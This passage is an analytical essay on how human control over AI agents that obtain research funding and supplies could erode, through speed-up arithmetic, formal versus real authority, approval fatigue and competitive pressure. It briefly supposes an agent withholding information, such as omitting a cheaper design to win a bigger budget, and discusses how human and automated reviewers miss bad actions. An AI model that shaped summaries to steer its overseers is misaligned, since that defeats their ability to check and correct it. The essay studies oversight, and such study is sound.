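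Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that someone could give an AI system most of the powers of a legal person through a limited liability company. The founder would write an operating agreement that makes the company follow the software's decisions, then withdraw, leaving it with no human members. Other lawyers doubt this would work. Many states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, and a bank would still want to know who controls it. Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI.

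## What those arrangements cost and whether they would last

If people keep the job of obtaining resources, an agent that works much faster than they do will have to wait for them. Suppose people keep a share *h* of a project's working time and an agent does the rest *s* times faster than people would. The project as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program will run on more processors. The speed-up can't exceed 1/*h*, however fast the agent becomes.

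In the surveys of American investigators, proposals and other work before an award took 21.1% of research time. If people keep doing that work and an agent does the rest ten times faster, the project runs about 3.4 times as fast. Even with a much faster agent, the limit is 4.7 times. All grant-related administration took 44.3% of research time in the 2018 survey. If people keep doing all of it, the project runs only about 2.0 times as fast, with a limit of 2.3. But a laboratory would have little reason to reserve all of it for people, since an agent could do much of it without securing any resources.

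As the agent gets faster, the human part takes up more of the remaining time. The figures below use the 21.1% share. The last column assumes that the agent would speed up obtaining resources as much as it speeds up everything else.

| Agent's speed (*s*) | Speed-up if people obtain the resources | Human share of remaining time | Further speed-up from handing that work over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 35% | 1.2 |
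| 10 | 3.4 | 73% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 96% | 22 |

The further speed-up equals 1 + *h*(*s* − 1), so it keeps growing as agents improve. A laboratory might decide that going 1.2 times as fast isn't worth the risk of letting an agent handle its money, but it would find a 22-fold speed-up much harder to turn down.

Human attention has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). By August, interactive AI agents worked six times as many hours as employees, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the agents spend more time waiting for people than working, but adds that the study doesn't discuss whether this matters to the business. An idle agent costs very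 little unless it also keeps chips or an instrument idle.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula includes only work, but much of a project's length is waiting. A funder doesn't decide any sooner because an agent wrote the application. Suppose the electrolyte project takes 20 months, with three spent obtaining resources, eleven on other work, and six waiting for the funder and suppliers. An agent that does the other work ten times faster cuts the total to 10.1 months. If it also obtains the resources ten times faster, the total is 7.4 months, so keeping people in that role adds 2.7 months. Without the waiting, giving the agent that role would cut the project from 4.1 months to 1.4, or by about two thirds.

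Experiments also take time. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) points out that even an automated laboratory can't hurry a chemical reaction or the growth of a cell line. Research that needs only compute has fewer such delays, and people have less to obtain for it. If people spend 2% of the working time arranging a compute budget, an agent that does the rest ten times as fast still speeds up the project about 8.5 times.

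Funders could reduce *h* by giving larger and longer grants. If each grant paid for twice as much research and took no more work to win, *h* would fall from 0.211 to about 0.12, and the ceiling would rise from 4.7 to 8.5. Laboratories can also hire more people, which the formula leaves out because it treats everyone's hours as if one person worked them in sequence. If three people split the human part equally and work in parallel, the speed-up with an agent ten times as fast rises from 3.4 to 6.7. Their wages would be a small expense for a project that uses millions of dollars of compute. Extra staff would help less with recruiting collaborators such as the microscopist.

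People can also apply for the next grant while the agent works on the current one. The agent then has to wait for money only if it is more than about 3.7 times as fast as people, because at that speed it finishes each grant's work before they have found more funding.

A laboratory could save even more time by having the agent prepare each application and a person check and sign it. If checking takes a tenth of the time that people used to spend on the whole job, an agent ten times as fast would make the project more than eight times as fast. But the person who signs might have much less control than someone reading the signature would assume.

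### Who decides when a person signs

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. Real authority goes to whoever has the relevant information.

In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. The superior has the right to choose, but a superior who has learned nothing does better to accept the subordinate's suggestion than to choose blindly, as long as the two want roughly similar things. If the superior finds out with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate effectively decides (1 − *E*)*e* of the time.

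Suppose a professor takes the time to understand 80% of spending decisions, and a student has a well-informed proposal for half of all decisions. The student then effectively makes 10% of the decisions, which is half of the 20% the professor doesn't understand. If an agent has a well-informed proposal 95% of the time, and the professor can now properly look into only one decision in ten, the agent effectively makes more than 85% of the decisions, even though the professor still signs every request.

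Aghion and Tirole discuss several conditions that affect a subordinate's real authority, including overload, urgency and lenient rules. A chemist who signs an agent's grant application may face all of these. The agent has read hundreds of calls, picked a funder, decided that the project needs 60 cells and 40 hours of microscope time, and written the case for both. The deadline is tomorrow, and the university accepts the application once the chemist signs it. The chemist can refuse to sign, but would have to redo much of the planning to know whether 45 cells would be enough, and may never hear about the funders the agent ruled out. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the theory to AI in management, argues that a system that proposes options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off.

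*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, request further checks, and overrule the recommendation or refer it to someone else. Otherwise approval may become a formality, and the signer may take the blame for results they couldn't control. Explanations from the AI aren't enough, because they haven't reliably improved the decisions people and AI systems make together. A clear explanation of why the project needs 60 cells might reassure the chemist without helping them judge whether that number is right.

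Close checking may reduce an AI agent's initiative less than an employee's. In Aghion and Tirole's theory, subordinates show more initiative when they have more real authority, so a boss who controls everything discourages it. An AI agent may work just as hard however often people overrule it. But it could have a reason to keep people uninformed. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), an early application of the theory to AI, suggests that a strategic AI's incentive to share information depends partly on what it believes the human knows. An agent that wanted a large budget might leave a cheaper design out of its summary.

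### How closely people check agents' work

Most of the evidence on human review comes from programming and from Anthropic, which sells the agents in question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers late 2025 and early 2026. Users with fewer than 50 sessions on its programming agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions. Users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving every step and started watching for trouble, which could be the better way to supervise.

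The study also looked at individual actions by other companies' agents that run on Claude. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of these actions overall, 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions using only the records it had, so any review outside those records was missed. Nearly half of the actions were in software engineering, so the figures are weak evidence about purchasing or fundraising.

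Claude Code also has to get some resources from its users. When it stopped of its own accord, it was asking 12% of the time for credentials or other access that it needed and the user controlled. More often, in 35% of cases, it was asking the user to choose between approaches it had proposed.

Claude Code originally asked for permission by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The high approval rate alone doesn't prove fatigue, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

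华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏*, a Chinese news report on Anthropic's findings, describes a later and more convincing experiment. In it, 1,053 paid testers did coding tasks in which one request had been replaced with an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers stopped the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after more than 50 requests. A second AI model that reviewed the same commands stopped 89%.

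The testers worked in an artificial setting, so they had less to lose than a chemist whose name is on a grant. People also seem to judge more carefully when they have more to review. In the same report, the rejection rate was 3% for single requests but 39% for whole plans. A laboratory might therefore get better review by asking someone to approve the project's full list of needs at once instead of each bottle of solvent separately.

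Even careful reviewers may adopt an agent's preferences. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, reports a randomised trial in which 50 experts in causal inference, the study of what causes what, analysed data with an AI agent and made a policy recommendation. A coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour at each of four analytical decisions and in the final recommendation. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. On the analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent.

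The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference there shifted participants' choices by 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. But its preferences on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. Similarly, an agent could largely settle what an application asks for by choosing the method and the number of cells, long before the chemist decides whether to sign. Both options in the trial were reasonable, so the results don't show that experts would follow bad advice. But planning a project involves many choices between reasonable options, and those choices determine how much money it needs.

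Careful review also takes time. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) stresses the need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. If a purchasing officer needs two hours to understand an order, they can review 20 in a 40-hour week. If agents submit 200 that week, the officer has 12 minutes for each. The officer could instead thoroughly check a random tenth of the orders. An agent that inflated 20 orders would then have an 88% chance of having at least one of them checked.

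### Pressure to hand the work over

Suppose two laboratories are racing to publish the same electrolyte result. If people obtain the resources in both, neither has an advantage. If one laboratory lets its agent obtain them, it finishes 2.7 months sooner in the example above. If the other follows, the race is even again, but people in both laboratories have given up control. Both might have preferred the original arrangement, yet each could abandon it for fear that the other would do so first.

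Delegating is also becoming easier. A laboratory doesn't need a special system to let an agent order solvent, because it can use a consumer agent such as OpenAI's Dots. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), a paper on supply chains, describes people gradually handing decisions to agents, often with approval steps or monitoring. Wilmers and colleagues found that as agents spread through Anthropic, the company processed more contracts and closed more sales per salesperson. Contracting and sales involve much the same skills as obtaining resources for research.

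An organisation that has handed over this work may find it hard to take back. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found few layoffs but reduced hiring. It also found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. If a university stopped training purchasing officers, it would eventually have nobody who could tell when an agent's order was wrong.

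Programming shows how quickly a human check can disappear. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that a second AI model would review actions by default for most subscribers, less than five months after the company described how it built the feature. One reason was that the automated reviewer had caught more dangerous commands than people did. An automated reviewer might also be better than a tired purchasing officer at catching bad orders. But it would help much less if it shared the buying agent's blind spots, as the two agents that managed Anthropic's shop did.

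### Who can insist on a person

Anthropic could change the default for its programming agent because no outside party required a person to approve each command. But when an agent tries to obtain resources, the funder, bank or supplier can refuse to deal with it. They gain little from the laboratory's speed and may lose money if something goes wrong.

Funders' rules also reduce the pressure to compete. The US National Institutes of Health's cap on applications applies to competing laboratories alike, so none can get ahead by having an agent submit more. Google DeepMind reports that researchers are already handing over proposal writing to agents, and that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants. Interviews give scientists a strong reason to understand the applications they sign, and so to take back some real authority. They also take more of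 scientists' time, and Google DeepMind warns that such measures could raise costs or favour established scientists.

Liability gives universities a reason to keep people involved, but those people may sign off on work without reviewing it carefully. An essay described in the Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* warns of a "responsibility gap", in which no human is clearly responsible when an AI system's errors or fabrications cause harm. A university can make someone formally responsible by requiring a signature, even if that person has no time to read the work.

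Careful review is more worthwhile when the possible loss is larger. Suppose reviewing an order takes $200 of a chemist's time and would prevent a $50,000 loss once in every thousand orders. The review would save an average of $50 per order, so the university would lose money by requiring it. For grants of $1 million that the funder could reclaim because of a false statement, the same review would save an average of $1,000 per grant. Liability is therefore more likely to preserve real human control over large commitments than over routine purchases.

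Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed of human and organisational change, more than progress in AI's capabilities, will limit how fast AI transforms society. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. If they are right, agents could become very good at obtaining resources long before hospitals and funders agree to deal with them directly.

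Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between what AI can do on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Persuading a funder is similarly open-ended, since no program can check whether a case is convincing. But this is a weaker reason to expect people to keep the work for long, because Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to continue improving quickly.

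They don't argue that today's institutions should stay as they are. They ask whether computer-based testing and redesigned regulation could speed up clinical trials. Funders could also shorten the six-month wait in the electrolyte example, but the work of the people who obtain the resources would then take up a larger share of the remaining time, which would strengthen the incentive to replace those people.

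People will probably keep control longest where an outsider can refuse to deal with an agent and would suffer from a mistake, as with patient data, hazardous chemicals and bank accounts. They will probably lose it soonest over routine orders and how a company divides its own chips, because there the organisation that gains from speed also sets the rules. Scientists may keep signing grant applications for many years while agents make more and more of the choices in them.
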